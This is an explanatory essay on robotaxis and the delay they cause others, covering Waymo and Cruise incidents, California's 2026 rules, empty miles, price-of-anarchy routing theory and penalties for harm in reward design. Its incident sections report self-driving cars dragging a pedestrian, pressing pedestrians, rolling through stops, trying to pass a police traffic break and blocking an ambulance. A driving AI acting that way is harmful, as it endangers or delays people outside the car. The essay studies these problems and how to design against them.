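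Sometimes a car has to do something it should normally never do. In August 2025 a grass fire closed Interstate 280 near Woodside, California, and police escorted stranded drivers the wrong way along the highway to an exit. One of the vehicles was a Waymo, and an officer had to take over from its software (The Almanac, 2025). We don't know why the car needed help. But an objective that penalises driving against traffic, like Gigaflow's, would discourage a car from following the escort unless it recognised that the police had changed the rule.

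A car that misreads a scene can also move when it should stay still. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The car stopped, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The state revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver.

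### Driving more assertively

Waymo's early cars yielded so readily that they could hold up traffic. The reporter Katherine Bindley recalled in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that they would always let the other driver go first at a four-way stop. Waymo has since changed this deliberately. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, says in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He says the change was needed to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

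His argument is reasonable. A robotaxi that waves everybody through can increase the total delay, as at the merge with ten cars close behind. But Waymo also benefits from assertive driving, because quicker trips free each car sooner for the next customer. The company's interest matches the public's when the car saves time by avoiding needless hesitation, but not when it does so by making a pedestrian hurry or another driver brake.

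Reports since the change suggest that both happen. Bindley said that a Waymo that reaches a stop first is now more likely to go first, as a human driver would, but that people had also seen the cars change lanes without signalling. A pedestrian told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo at a crosswalk started accelerating as soon as he had cleared the front of it. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) also describes the cars slowing down at stop signs without stopping. These are anecdotes, and none of the three reports measures whether other road users gained or lost time overall.

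Tesla lets customers choose among several speed profiles in its driver-assistance software, which a person must supervise. In October 2025, Tesla's release notes introduced a profile called Mad Max, with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the Hurry profile. The person who picks a faster profile saves time, while other people on the road bear part of any added risk. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* mentions recent testing in which Tesla's software sped and passed cyclists illegally, but does not link this behaviour to any particular profile.

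### Incidents with no established cause

In September 2025 a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers in San Bruno, California. The police called it a "glitch", and a Waymo spokesperson said that the system "is designed to respect the rules of the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). We can't tell from the turn alone whether the new driving style was to blame, because the car may have missed the sign rather than ignored it to save time.

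The Austin case of March 2026 is harder to judge. An ambulance heading to a deadly shooting on West Sixth Street came upon a Waymo stopped in the road. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes footage in which the car inches forward but does not clear the way. An officer then appears to speak to the company through the car's external speaker, gets in and drives it away. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to make room and that the officer had assisted. Robert Luckritz, chief of the local emergency medical service, said his crews were on the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the delay had affected any patient.

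Waymo's account is compatible with the footage. The car may have recognised the ambulance but chosen a way of moving aside that took too long. The fault would then be in its planning, though we can't tell from the video whether the planning gave any weight to the ambulance's delay. Luckritz's statement covers only the outcome of this emergency, and a similar delay could matter much more to a patient whose heart had stopped.

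On 6 November 2026 a Waymo on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area tried to get past a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold traffic while crews clear the road ahead. Officers steered into its path, and the Waymo then stayed behind them. Jalopnik describes the car as trying to speed past, while Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes it as edging towards a gap and hesitating. Waymo had not commented on the cause when Police1 published *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

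Perhaps the software did not recognise the traffic break and detected only slow cars beside an open lane. Or it may have recognised the patrol cars but given too much weight to making progress. A car rewarded for progress would try to pass in either case, so the video can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters to the engineers because reducing the weight on progress would do little for a car that can't recognise a traffic break. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco leans towards the first kind of explanation for such incidents. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), he says that a self-driving car can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context".

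Making every car slower and more hesitant might have helped at the traffic break, where the right action was to wait, but it would have made the blackout worse, and a car blocking an ambulance needs to move quickly. A useful objective would have to reward keeping out of other people's way, and the car would also have to recognise when it is in the way.

### California's new rules

California adopted new rules for self-driving cars in April 2026, partly in response to such incidents. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main ones:

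- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message.
- Police can send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars commits a moving violation.
- The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, or the weather its cars drive in.

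The first rule would have helped during the blackout, when a dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Under the second rule, an official tells the company where its cars must not go, so the cars don't have to understand the emergency. But this works best for longer emergencies. In Austin, crews reached the scene in under a minute, so a two-minute deadline would have been too late for the first ambulance.

The California State Assembly paper points out that the rules specify no penalty for a notice, whereas a human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence. Arizona and Texas let police cite the registered owner of a driverless car, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company has more to fear from restrictions on its permit than from notices. The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did, but in November it was able to close the freeways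 to Waymo while leaving the rest of its service running. According to WFTV, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that the ban threatens Waymo's airport business. The ban gives Waymo a strong financial reason to keep its cars out of construction zones, but no comparable reason to avoid holding up ordinary drivers.

The state will also collect more data, but that data could still leave out much of the delay robotaxis cause. Companies must now report "immobilizations", where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 96% of the long stops during the blackout ended with the car driving on by itself, so they would not count. The Public Utilities Commission's measure includes stops of two minutes or more where the car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo normally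 treats those figures as confidential and stressed that it was releasing the blackout numbers voluntarily. Senator Edward Markey investigated the companies' remote operators and, in a letter to NHTSA, called the industry "deeply opaque" about its reliance on them (Markey, 2026).

### Crash comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. In December 2025, NPR reported the company's figure that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. A later comparison covering 170 million miles put the reduction at 92%, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). Even if the true reduction were considerably smaller, it would greatly benefit other road users, because many people hurt in crashes are outside the car that caused them.

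Both figures are Waymo's own, and Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. A fair comparison must use human drivers on similar roads at similar times and allow for the minor crashes that people never report. The California State Assembly paper counts 218 injury crashes and two deaths that self-driving car companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021, but these totals don't show who was at fault or how human drivers would have done over the same distance. An independent team with access to the detailed data could test Waymo's claim properly.

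A crash comparison leaves out most of the harm described in this section. The cars that stopped during the blackout delayed traffic but, as far as Waymo's filing shows, injured no one. The Austin car blocked an ambulance without hitting it. The recent construction-zone entries put workers at risk, but by Waymo's account they involved no collisions, so they would not affect its crash rate. Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers and still delay other people more than human drivers do. We have reasonable evidence that they are much safer, but no good measurement of whether they cause more delay.

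### Empty miles

Robotaxis take up road space even when they are empty and not blocking a street. Researchers worried about this before robotaxis were common. In *The Autonomous Vehicle Parking Problem*, Adam Millard-Ball (2019) used a traffic simulation of downtown San Francisco to study self-driving cars that drop off their passengers and then drive around to avoid paying for parking. He concluded that self-driving cars could more than double vehicle travel to, from and within dense city centres.

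His analysis also shows that congestion can make circling cheaper than parking for such cars. In an invented example, driving costs 20 cents a mile and parking costs $3 an hour. Circling at 20 miles an hour costs $4 an hour, which is more than parking, but circling at 2 miles an hour costs only 40 cents an hour. A car that minimises its owner's costs therefore has an incentive to use slow streets when it has nowhere to go, and its circling makes them slower for everybody else.

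Robotaxi fleets now provide real measurements, although these fleets differ from the private cars in the simulation. The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization* reports that the share of Waymo's California miles driven without a passenger fell from 51.5% in January 2024 to 44.3% in September 2025, or from about 1.06 empty miles for each mile with a passenger to about 0.80. But Waymo's trips in the state grew about 26-fold over two years, so its total empty miles must have risen steeply.

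Some empty driving is unavoidable, because a taxi has to reach its next passenger. But Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, found that two thirds of the empty miles came from cars waiting for a request, according to *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic*. With 44% of the fleet's miles driven empty, that is about 29% of its total miles. The figures do not show why the waiting cars kept moving. The cars may have been avoiding parking fees, unable to find a legal space, or heading for places where the next request was likely.

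*Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed roughly the first thousand days of Waymo's commercial service in California. Streetsblog California (2026) reports from this study that the cars now spend an average of 18 minutes empty between passengers, and that their share of empty miles is similar to that of conventional ride-hailing. Replacing ride-hailing trips with robotaxi trips may therefore not add much traffic, but replacing private car trips could add a lot, because a private car parked between trips adds no empty miles.

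None of these studies estimates how much time other drivers lose because of empty miles. Researchers would need to know where and when the cars drove, because an empty car delays many more drivers on a crowded street at rush hour than at three in the morning. Abdelhalim had only monthly totals because the public versions of Waymo's reports are heavily redacted.

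## Why cars that each take the fastest route can slow everyone down

A car that never blocks a street or misreads a scene can still delay other people through its choice of route. Each extra car on a busy road slows the others slightly. Navigation software that picks the fastest route for its passenger accounts for how traffic will delay her, but not for how much her car will delay everyone else. When every car chooses its route this way, the group can lose a lot of time, even though each car took the route that seemed fastest for its own passenger.

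### User equilibrium and the lowest total

Traffic engineers usually use a principle that the British researcher John Wardrop set out in 1952 to predict which routes drivers will take. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) defines a *Wardrop equilibrium*, or user equilibrium, as a pattern of traffic in which no route in use takes longer than any other route between the same two places. All the routes in use then take equally long, so no driver can save time by switching.

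A planner who wanted the lowest total travel time would often choose different routes from the ones drivers choose for themselves. Suppose the time to cross a link is 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it. Two cars take 20 minutes each, for a total of 40. If a third car joins, all three take 30 minutes, for a total of 90. The third driver's own trip takes 30 minutes, but she adds 50 minutes to the total because she also delays the other two drivers by 10 minutes each.

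In general, the total travel time is L = Σ xₐtₐ(xₐ), where xₐ is the traffic on link a and tₐ(xₐ) is the time each car takes to cross it. When traffic on a link rises slightly, the total rises, for each added car, by

tₐ(xₐ) + xₐtₐ′(xₐ)

Here tₐ′ is the rate at which travel time on the link rises with traffic. A driver looking for the fastest route considers only tₐ(xₐ), her own travel time. The rest of the expression is the delay she causes other drivers, which is an externality and the amount an ideal congestion toll would charge.

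### Four drivers and a shortcut

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) uses a network small enough to work out by hand. Four drivers travel from S to E through either A or B. The links from S to A and from B to E each take 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on that link. The links from A to E and from S to B each take 45 minutes, however many cars use them.

If two drivers take each route, each driver spends 20 minutes on the link that slows with traffic and 45 minutes on the other link, so every trip takes 65 minutes. A driver who switched would be the third car on her new route, and her trip would take 75 minutes. Nobody switches, so the four trips take a total of 260 minutes.

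Suppose the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time at all. A driver who was going through A can cross to B and finish on the link from B to E. She spends 20 minutes reaching A and 30 minutes on the last link, where she is the third car, so her trip falls from 65 minutes to 50. But the two drivers going through B each take 10 minutes longer, and the total travel time rises to 265 minutes. The table shows what happens if the others follow one at a time.

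| Drivers using the shortcut | Minutes by the shortcut | Minutes by S–A–E | Minutes by S–B–E | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 (two drivers) | 65 (two drivers) | 260 |
| 1 | 50 | 65 (one driver) | 75 (two drivers) | 265 |
| 2 | 60 | 75 (one driver) | 75 (one driver) | 270 |
| 3 | 70 | – | 85 (one driver) | 295 |
| 4 | 80 | – | – | 320 |

Each driver who switches saves between 5 and 15 minutes, but each switch increases the group's total travel time. Once all four have switched, they each take 80 minutes. A driver who went back to her old route would take 85 minutes, so nobody switches back.

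The result is the same whatever order the drivers switch in. Reaching B through A takes at most 40 minutes, and so does going from A to E through B. The direct link takes 45 minutes in each case. The shortcut is therefore the quickest choice for each driver in this four-player prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other three do, just as driving on was always better in the two merges between the same cars.

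The *price of anarchy* is the group's total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total it could reach with full coordination. Here it is 320/260, or about 1.23. A planner who controlled all four cars would reach the lowest total by leaving the shortcut empty.

This is Braess's paradox, which Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Adding a road can slow everyone down, so closing a road can sometimes shorten everyone's trip. Steinberg and Zangwill showed in 1983 that, under certain assumptions, a new route chosen at random is about as likely to cause the paradox as not.

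With more cars, the shortcut can help if only some drivers use it. Suppose 4,000 drivers use the same network, and the two links that slow with traffic each take one minute per 100 cars. At equilibrium, everyone still takes 80 minutes. The best plan would send 500 drivers through the shortcut and 1,750 along each of the other two routes, for an average of about 64.7 minutes, slightly better than with no shortcut. But those 500 would take 45 minutes while everyone else took 67.5, so all the other drivers would want to use the shortcut too.

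### Pigou's two roads and the 4/3 bound

The economist Arthur Pigou described a simpler case in 1920. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) gives a version with ten drivers, a narrow bridge and a broad freeway. Crossing the bridge takes as many minutes as there are cars on it, while the freeway always takes ten.

The total is lowest, at 75 minutes (5 × 5 + 5 × 10), when five drivers take each road. But a driver on the freeway could then cut her trip from 10 minutes to 6 by becoming the sixth car on the bridge. If drivers keep switching until the bridge is no longer faster, all ten are on it and take 10 minutes each, for a total of 100. The price of anarchy is 100/75, or 4/3. Nobody is better off than under the even split, since five drivers take 10 minutes instead of 5 and the other five still take 10. Closing either road would leave the total at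 100, so this loss is not a case of Braess's paradox.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that no network does proportionally worse than Pigou's two roads if delays are linear, meaning that each link takes a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, notes that this bound holds whatever the network's structure. It therefore applies even to a city with thousands of junctions.

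The proof is short. Let x be the traffic at equilibrium and y the traffic under the best plan.

1. At equilibrium everyone is on a fastest route. If the link times stayed fixed at their equilibrium values, moving cars to the planner's routes could not save any time. So Σ x·t(x) ≤ Σ y·t(x).
2. The planner's routes do change the link times. If t(x) = ax + b, then on each link y·t(x) is larger than y·t(y) by a·y(x − y). This is never more than ax²/4, the value it takes when y is half of x, and ax²/4 is at most a quarter of x·t(x).
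3. Adding up the links gives L(x) ≤ L(y) + L(x)/4, which means that L(x) ≤ (4/3)·L(y).

The proof treats traffic as a continuous flow in which each car has a negligible effect. When there are few drivers, one driver switching routes changes travel times noticeably. *The Price of Anarchy for Selfish Ring Routing is Two* (2012) cites results showing that the limit for linear delays is then 2.5 instead of 4/3. The four-driver network, at 1.23, is below both limits.

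### When delay rises more steeply

Real roads don't slow down in a straight line. A road that is half full runs almost freely, but a few more cars on a nearly full road can bring it to a crawl. The bound rises with the steepness of the delay:

| Delay grows with | Highest possible price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| traffic | 1.33 |
| its square | 1.63 |
| its cube | 1.90 |
| its fourth power | 2.15 |
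| its tenth power | 3.51 |

Transport planners often model delay on a road as rising with the fourth power of traffic. Inefficiency can be measured by dividing the total travel time when each driver takes the fastest route by the lowest total possible. *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) estimates that if this ratio rose from 4/3 to 2.15 in Singapore, the city would lose about 730,000 more working hours every day.

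*Resource Augmentation* (2020) uses a version of Pigou's example to show that the ratio has no upper limit if delay can rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic. Suppose the freeway always takes one hour, and the bridge takes one hour when everybody uses it, with delay growing as the tenth power of traffic. At equilibrium, everybody takes the bridge. If about 21% of drivers moved to the freeway, the remaining 79% would cross in under six minutes. Those who moved would still take an hour, so none of them has a reason to switch. As delay becomes steeper, fewer drivers would need to move to speed up the bridge for everyone else, but they would still gain nothing by moving.

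### Estimates from real cities

These bounds describe the worst possible network, so researchers have tried to estimate how much time drivers in real cities lose this way. Youn and colleagues modelled the principal roads of Boston, London and New York. Their Boston network had 88 junctions and 246 one-way links. They took distances and lane counts from Google Maps, assumed a 35 mph limit everywhere, and let delay grow with the tenth power of traffic. They sent all the traffic from one starting point to one destination and calculated both the equilibrium and the lowest possible total travel time.

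The ratio peaked at about 1.30 for trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common, with 10,000 vehicles an hour. It reached 1.24 for a trip across central London and 1.28 for one from Lower Manhattan to the Queens Midtown Tunnel. A ratio of 1.30 means that total travel time is 30% above the minimum, so the Boston drivers waste about 23% of their travel time, not 30% as Youn and colleagues write.

Both parts of each ratio come from the same model, so the figures isolate the effect of selfish routing better than most later estimates do. But they are the highest values for a single pair of places, in a city with no other traffic. The research group reports broadly similar results for other pairs. The bibliography of *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games* (2023) lists an erratum to the paper, which is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

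Zhang and colleagues found a larger loss in Eastern Massachusetts. They used average speeds on more than 13,000 road segments for every minute of 2012 to infer how many cars were on each highway, then estimated the delay curve and the set of trips that best explained the traffic. For evening traffic in April 2012, the ratio averaged about 1.5 on three highway networks of different sizes, and on one of them it passed 2.2 on some days. An average of 1.5 would mean that perfect coordination could cut total travel time by a third.

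That seems too high as an estimate of the effect of selfish routing alone. Zhang and colleagues compared the best plan with the traffic they inferred from recorded speeds, not with an equilibrium computed from their model. Their ratio therefore also includes any errors in the model and the time drivers lost by choosing slow routes.

The lowest overall figure comes from Singapore, where thousands of students carried sensors that recorded their trips to school. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) divided the time these trips took by the time Google Directions gave for the same trips. The ratio was between 1.11 and 1.22 overall. It was about 1 for public transport. For cars, it was 1.40 using Google's heavy-traffic times and 1.94 using its light-traffic times.

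Monnot and colleagues call this measure an empirical price of anarchy, but it differs from the standard price of anarchy. Google Directions suggests a fast trip for one person through existing traffic. It does not give the time that trip would take if everyone were coordinated. A city where all drivers followed Google's fastest routes into the same jam could score close to 1 while losing a great deal of time to selfish routing. The Singapore figures are therefore better evidence about how well people choose routes than about how much time coordination would save.

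The ratio also depends on the amount of traffic. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) describes the same pattern in Boston, London and New York, where the ratio is 1 in light traffic, goes up and down in moderate traffic, and returns to 1 in very heavy traffic. Pigou's example shows why. With five drivers, the equilibrium and the best plan both put everyone on the bridge, so the ratio is 1. With ten drivers, it is 1.33. With 100 drivers, the equilibrium puts 10 on the bridge and 90 on the freeway, which takes a total of 1,000 minutes. The best plan puts five on the bridge and takes 975, so the ratio is only 1.03. A city could therefore get very different estimates at seven and at nine in the morning.

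### Road closures that improved traffic

Braess's paradox predicts that closing certain roads would shorten trips. Youn and colleagues tested this in their model by closing one road segment at a time. Most closures made traffic worse, but closing any one of six segments in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York reduced travel time. They point out that, like the shortcut in the example with 4,000 drivers, these segments could be useful if drivers cooperated. A different start or destination could also change which segments are harmful.

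There are several real examples:

- In Stuttgart, traffic did not improve after the city invested in its road network in 1969 until it closed a section of newly built road.
- New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and congestion in the area fell.
- Seoul removed the Cheonggye Expressway to restore a stream, and traffic around the city sped up.
- New York closed parts of Broadway around Times Square in 2009. Traffic flow improved, and the city made the pedestrian plazas permanent.

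The Strand in London may be another example. According to Kwon and colleagues, Westminster City Council expected that closing it to motor traffic would improve the movement of vehicles, but this was not a measured result.

These cases are suggestive, but they don't show that the paradox was the cause. Youn and colleagues called the earlier evidence sketchy. Closing a road can also speed up traffic because fewer people drive. Paul Lecroart, a planner for the Paris region, noted in 2012 that some car trips disappear when a city removes a main road. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen the same year, drivers used the other bridges more, but the total number of cars crossing the river fell. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to follow the same trips before and after a closure.

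### Why better planning does not help

A better map or a faster computer would not have helped the four drivers, because each could already predict accurately that leaving the shortcut would lengthen the trip from 80 minutes to 85. Better planning would only have brought them to this equilibrium sooner.

Experiments with learning agents support this. Gemp and colleagues had four simulated drivers start with random route choices and adjust them to shorten their own commutes. Across 1,000 runs, ordinary learners converged on the 80-minute equilibrium. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites other work in which reinforcement-learning agents in Braess's network did considerably better as a group than perfectly rational drivers would. Those agents were also self-interested, so they probably did better because they didn't always take the fastest route. If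 so, making them better at finding it could slow them all down.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that navigation apps could rank routes by the driver's own travel time plus the delay she causes others. This would work if everybody followed the advice, because it changes what the software optimises. But a driver with a second app could still find a quicker route, and she would have as much reason to take it as before.

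### Do drivers know the fastest route?

Wardrop's principle assumes that drivers know how long every route will take, but the Singapore data suggest that many don't. In *Routing Games in the Wild*, Monnot and colleagues compared students who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time and by the same means of transport. Compared with the fastest student in their group, the others typically took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer, and on average nearly 6 minutes longer. An average trip took about 29 minutes.

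Yet about 94% of the students who used the same means of transport every day also took the same route each day, so most were not experimenting. Traffic can therefore settle into a stable pattern that isn't a Wardrop equilibrium. Some of the gap may be because students preferred a cheaper or more comfortable trip, or because they lived in slightly different places.

Self-driving cars with live traffic data would probably come much closer to Wardrop's assumption. This would save some drivers from needlessly slow routes, but it could also remove the accidental benefit of some drivers not knowing about a shortcut. If only two of the four drivers know about the shortcut, they take 60 minutes and the others take 75, for a total of 270. Once all four know, everyone takes 80 minutes, which is slower even for the two who hadn't known about it.

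### Are all drivers alike?

The basic model also assumes that every driver chooses independently and wants only a short trip, which does not fit robotaxi fleets well. *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models companies that run both self-driving and human-driven taxis. A self-driving taxi takes the fastest route to pick up a customer, but the company may send it a slower way once the customer is on board. Human drivers take the fastest route with a customer on board but may take a slower one to the pickup, partly because they follow their own preferences when the car is empty.

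A company with many cars on the same roads has some reason to limit congestion, because its cars delay one another. Suppose one company owns two of the four cars and wants to minimize their combined travel time. If both use the shortcut, they take 160 minutes in total. If the company sends one through A and the other through B, they take 75 minutes each, or 150 in total, and the two independent drivers take 60 minutes each. The company has acted only in its own interest, but it has reduced the total for all four cars from 320 minutes to 270. However, its customers may well notice that their trips now take 15 minutes longer than everyone else's.

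This result depends on the company caring about its cars' travel time, so a large fleet does not guarantee less congestion. Hou and colleagues assume that companies maximise profit, and cite research suggesting that profit-driven fleets can concentrate cars in busy, congested areas.

A minute's delay also matters more to some people than to others, and a delivery driver and a tourist may not be affected equally. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) estimates the ratio for a simplified network of Zurich with 188 junctions and 14,178 trips. Even without tolls, the estimate depended on how much a delay to one group was assumed to matter compared with a delay to another. Using total travel time avoids this comparison by counting everyone's minutes equally, but it ignores real differences between people.

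### Is the number of trips fixed?

All the ratios so far compare two ways of routing the same trips. Assuming the same trips is reasonable for one morning's traffic but doubtful over several years, because faster roads attract more drivers. In the four-driver network, closing the shortcut cuts every trip from 80 minutes to 65. If the improvement attracts a fifth driver, three people take 75 minutes and two take 65. Everyone who drove before still saves time, but the total travel time is 355 minutes, up from 320 before the closure. The total is higher because one more person is now making a trip she values, so the increase doesn't show that the closure failed.

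Monnot and colleagues raise a more serious problem. The ratio takes the number of cars as given, so a city can have a price of anarchy close to 1 while its roads are jammed, because no rerouting would help. They propose comparing actual travel times with the time each person would take on an empty network, a measure they call the "stress of catastrophe", and estimate it at 1.34 for the Singapore students. This measure also counts delay that no choice of routes could remove, so it reflects how congested a city is more than how much time better routing could save.

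For self-driving cars, the number of trips may matter as much as the routes. Hou and colleagues cite studies in which extensive automation increased both how much people traveled and how many empty cars were on the road. A fleet could therefore follow the best possible routes and still slow a city's traffic if it added enough cars.

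## Penalising harm to other agents

The most direct way to make a car take account of the delay it causes is to keep its own objective and subtract a penalty for the harm it does to others:

score = own reward − λ × harm to others

The designer chooses the weight λ. At the merge, yielding delays A's passenger by 1 second and saves B's passenger 6 seconds. If harm means seconds of delay to B, any λ above 1/6 makes A yield. Defining harm in a way a computer can measure is harder than writing the formula, and researchers' definitions lead to very different driving.

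### General impact penalties

A designer can penalise large changes to the surroundings in general, instead of listing every object the agent shouldn't damage. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2019, called relative reachability. As Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe it, the penalty is the average reduction in the agent's ability to reach other states of the world, compared with a baseline such as having done nothing. Breaking a vase brings a large penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which that vase is intact. Moving the vase brings a small one because the agent can move it back.

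Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of extra goals, which can be random. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the penalty for taking action a in situation s as

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Qᵢ is the highest score the agent could expect on extra goal i after that action, and a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. The idea is that an action with large effects on many unrelated goals probably also affects something people care about.

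Neither measure depends on what people want. Relative reachability penalises any irreversible change, even one that everybody would welcome. Attainable utility preservation takes the absolute value of each change, so it penalises gaining an ability as much as losing one. This is deliberate, since penalising only losses could give the agent a reason to protect or manipulate particular abilities, but it also discourages useful actions.

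*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. The scenario is based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one layout, the vat stood on the agent's shortest path. An agent with no penalty smashed it to save time, and so freed the trapped person in 98.7% of episodes. A side-effect penalty built from random goals reduced the rescue rate to 0.3%. Adding a reward for improving the trapped person's situation, which the agent estimated by imagining itself in the same place, raised the rate to 99.8%.

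Both general penalties also measure the agent's own abilities, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes of attainable utility preservation. This can give the wrong answer at the merge. If driving on is the baseline action, yielding is penalised because it puts car A a second further from everywhere it might go, and the calculation leaves out B's 6 seconds.

### Other agents' future value

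"Be Considerate" bases the penalty on other agents' prospects instead. The acting agent collects its own reward until it finishes. Its last reward then includes an extra term for the state s′ in which it leaves the world:

α₁r₁ + γα₂F(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, γ is the discount factor, and the "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight its own interests and other people's. F is built from value functions V, each of which gives the total reward another person can expect from s′ onwards, such as minus the number of seconds her trip will take.

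The agent usually doesn't know what other people want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore give it a list of possible value functions, each with a probability P(V). The list can represent several people, or several guesses about one person. They propose three ways to combine them:

- **Expected value:** Σ P(V)·V(s′)
- **Worst case:** the lowest V(s′) on the list
- **Harm only:** Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state before the agent acted

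Suppose a robotaxi has dropped off its passenger and can wait where it is or in one of two other places. The next vehicle to pass will be a van with probability 0.8 or a bus with probability 0.2. The delays below are invented, and the example leaves out the taxi's own costs.

| Where the taxi waits | Van's delay | Bus's delay | Expected value | Worst case | Harm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 10 s | 4 s | −8.8 | −10 | **−8.8** |
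| By the bus stop | 0 s | 20 s | **−4** | −20 | −12 |
| Round the corner | 7 s | 7 s | −7 | **−7** | −9.4 |

Each formula puts the taxi in a different place. The expected value is best at the bus stop, because a van is much more likely. The worst case is best at the corner, where nobody waits more than 7 seconds. The harm-only version keeps the taxi where it is, because either move would delay the bus more than staying does, and the formula doesn't count the benefit to the van.

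The same split appeared in a gridworld where six agents wanted to play with one doll. With the expected value, the first agent left the doll near most of the others. With the worst case, it left the doll where the agent furthest from it had the shortest possible walk. With the harm-only version, it left the doll in its original place, because moving it would have made things worse for one agent.

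### Results in the gridworlds

Kitchen tests compared the expected-value version with an ordinary reward and with an adaptation of a later method by Krakovna and colleagues, which protects the acting agent's own ability to do future tasks. The table lists the extra steps taken by the first cook, then by the next one.

| Task | Ordinary reward | Own future tasks | Others' future value |
|---|---|---|---|
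| Salad | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The methods lead to different behaviour when the two cooks have different needs or abilities. In the peanut test, the next cook had an allergy and needed the kitchen disinfected. The first cook had no allergy, so protecting its own future tasks led it only to clean. In the salt test, a tall cook left the salt on a shelf that the next cook could reach only with an extra step. A car that judged harm by its own abilities could make similar mistakes, such as leaving a gap wide enough for itself but too narrow for a lorry.

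Another variant protects people's ability to act by rewarding the agent according to the probability that the next person can start what she wants to do, regardless of how well it then goes for her. In one test, five other agents might need a key, but some could not enter every room. With α₂ = 1, the agent left the key in the nearest room, where 40% of the others could get it. With α₂ = 5, it walked further and left the key where 80% could get it. With α₂ = 25, it left the key in a distant common area that all of them could enter.

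In these tests the other agents act only after the first has finished, which is a poor model of traffic. An earlier version of the paper also covers agents that act at the same time. In that test, two agents each had to build a box, but they had only one key between them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave one agent a share α₂ of the other's reward and kept α₁ at 1.

| α₂ | Caring agent | Other agent | Total |
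|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lost the caring agent 1 point and saved the other 90, so any weight above 1/90 was enough to make it do so. With a weight above 1, the caring agent let the other use the key first, which changed who waited but did not improve the total. In a version where the agents took turns, a high weight lowered the average, because the first agent carried materials for the second and lost more by doing so than the second saved.

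These results show that the formula works when the agent knows what other people value. The experiments mostly gave the agent that knowledge, or a short list of possibilities. A car would have to use a stranger's driving to estimate what she wants, and if the estimate is wrong, the added term can cause harm instead of preventing it.

### Harm compared with what?

"Be Considerate" uses the state before the agent acted as its baseline, which is reasonable in a kitchen where objects stay put unless somebody moves them. On a road, conditions change whatever the car does. If rush hour begins during a trip, other drivers' prospects are worse at the end than at the start, and the penalty would count the whole difference as harm done by the car.

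Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, compare what happens to another driver with what would have happened under a different plan. They add this term to the car's costs:

λ × max(0, C − C_alt)

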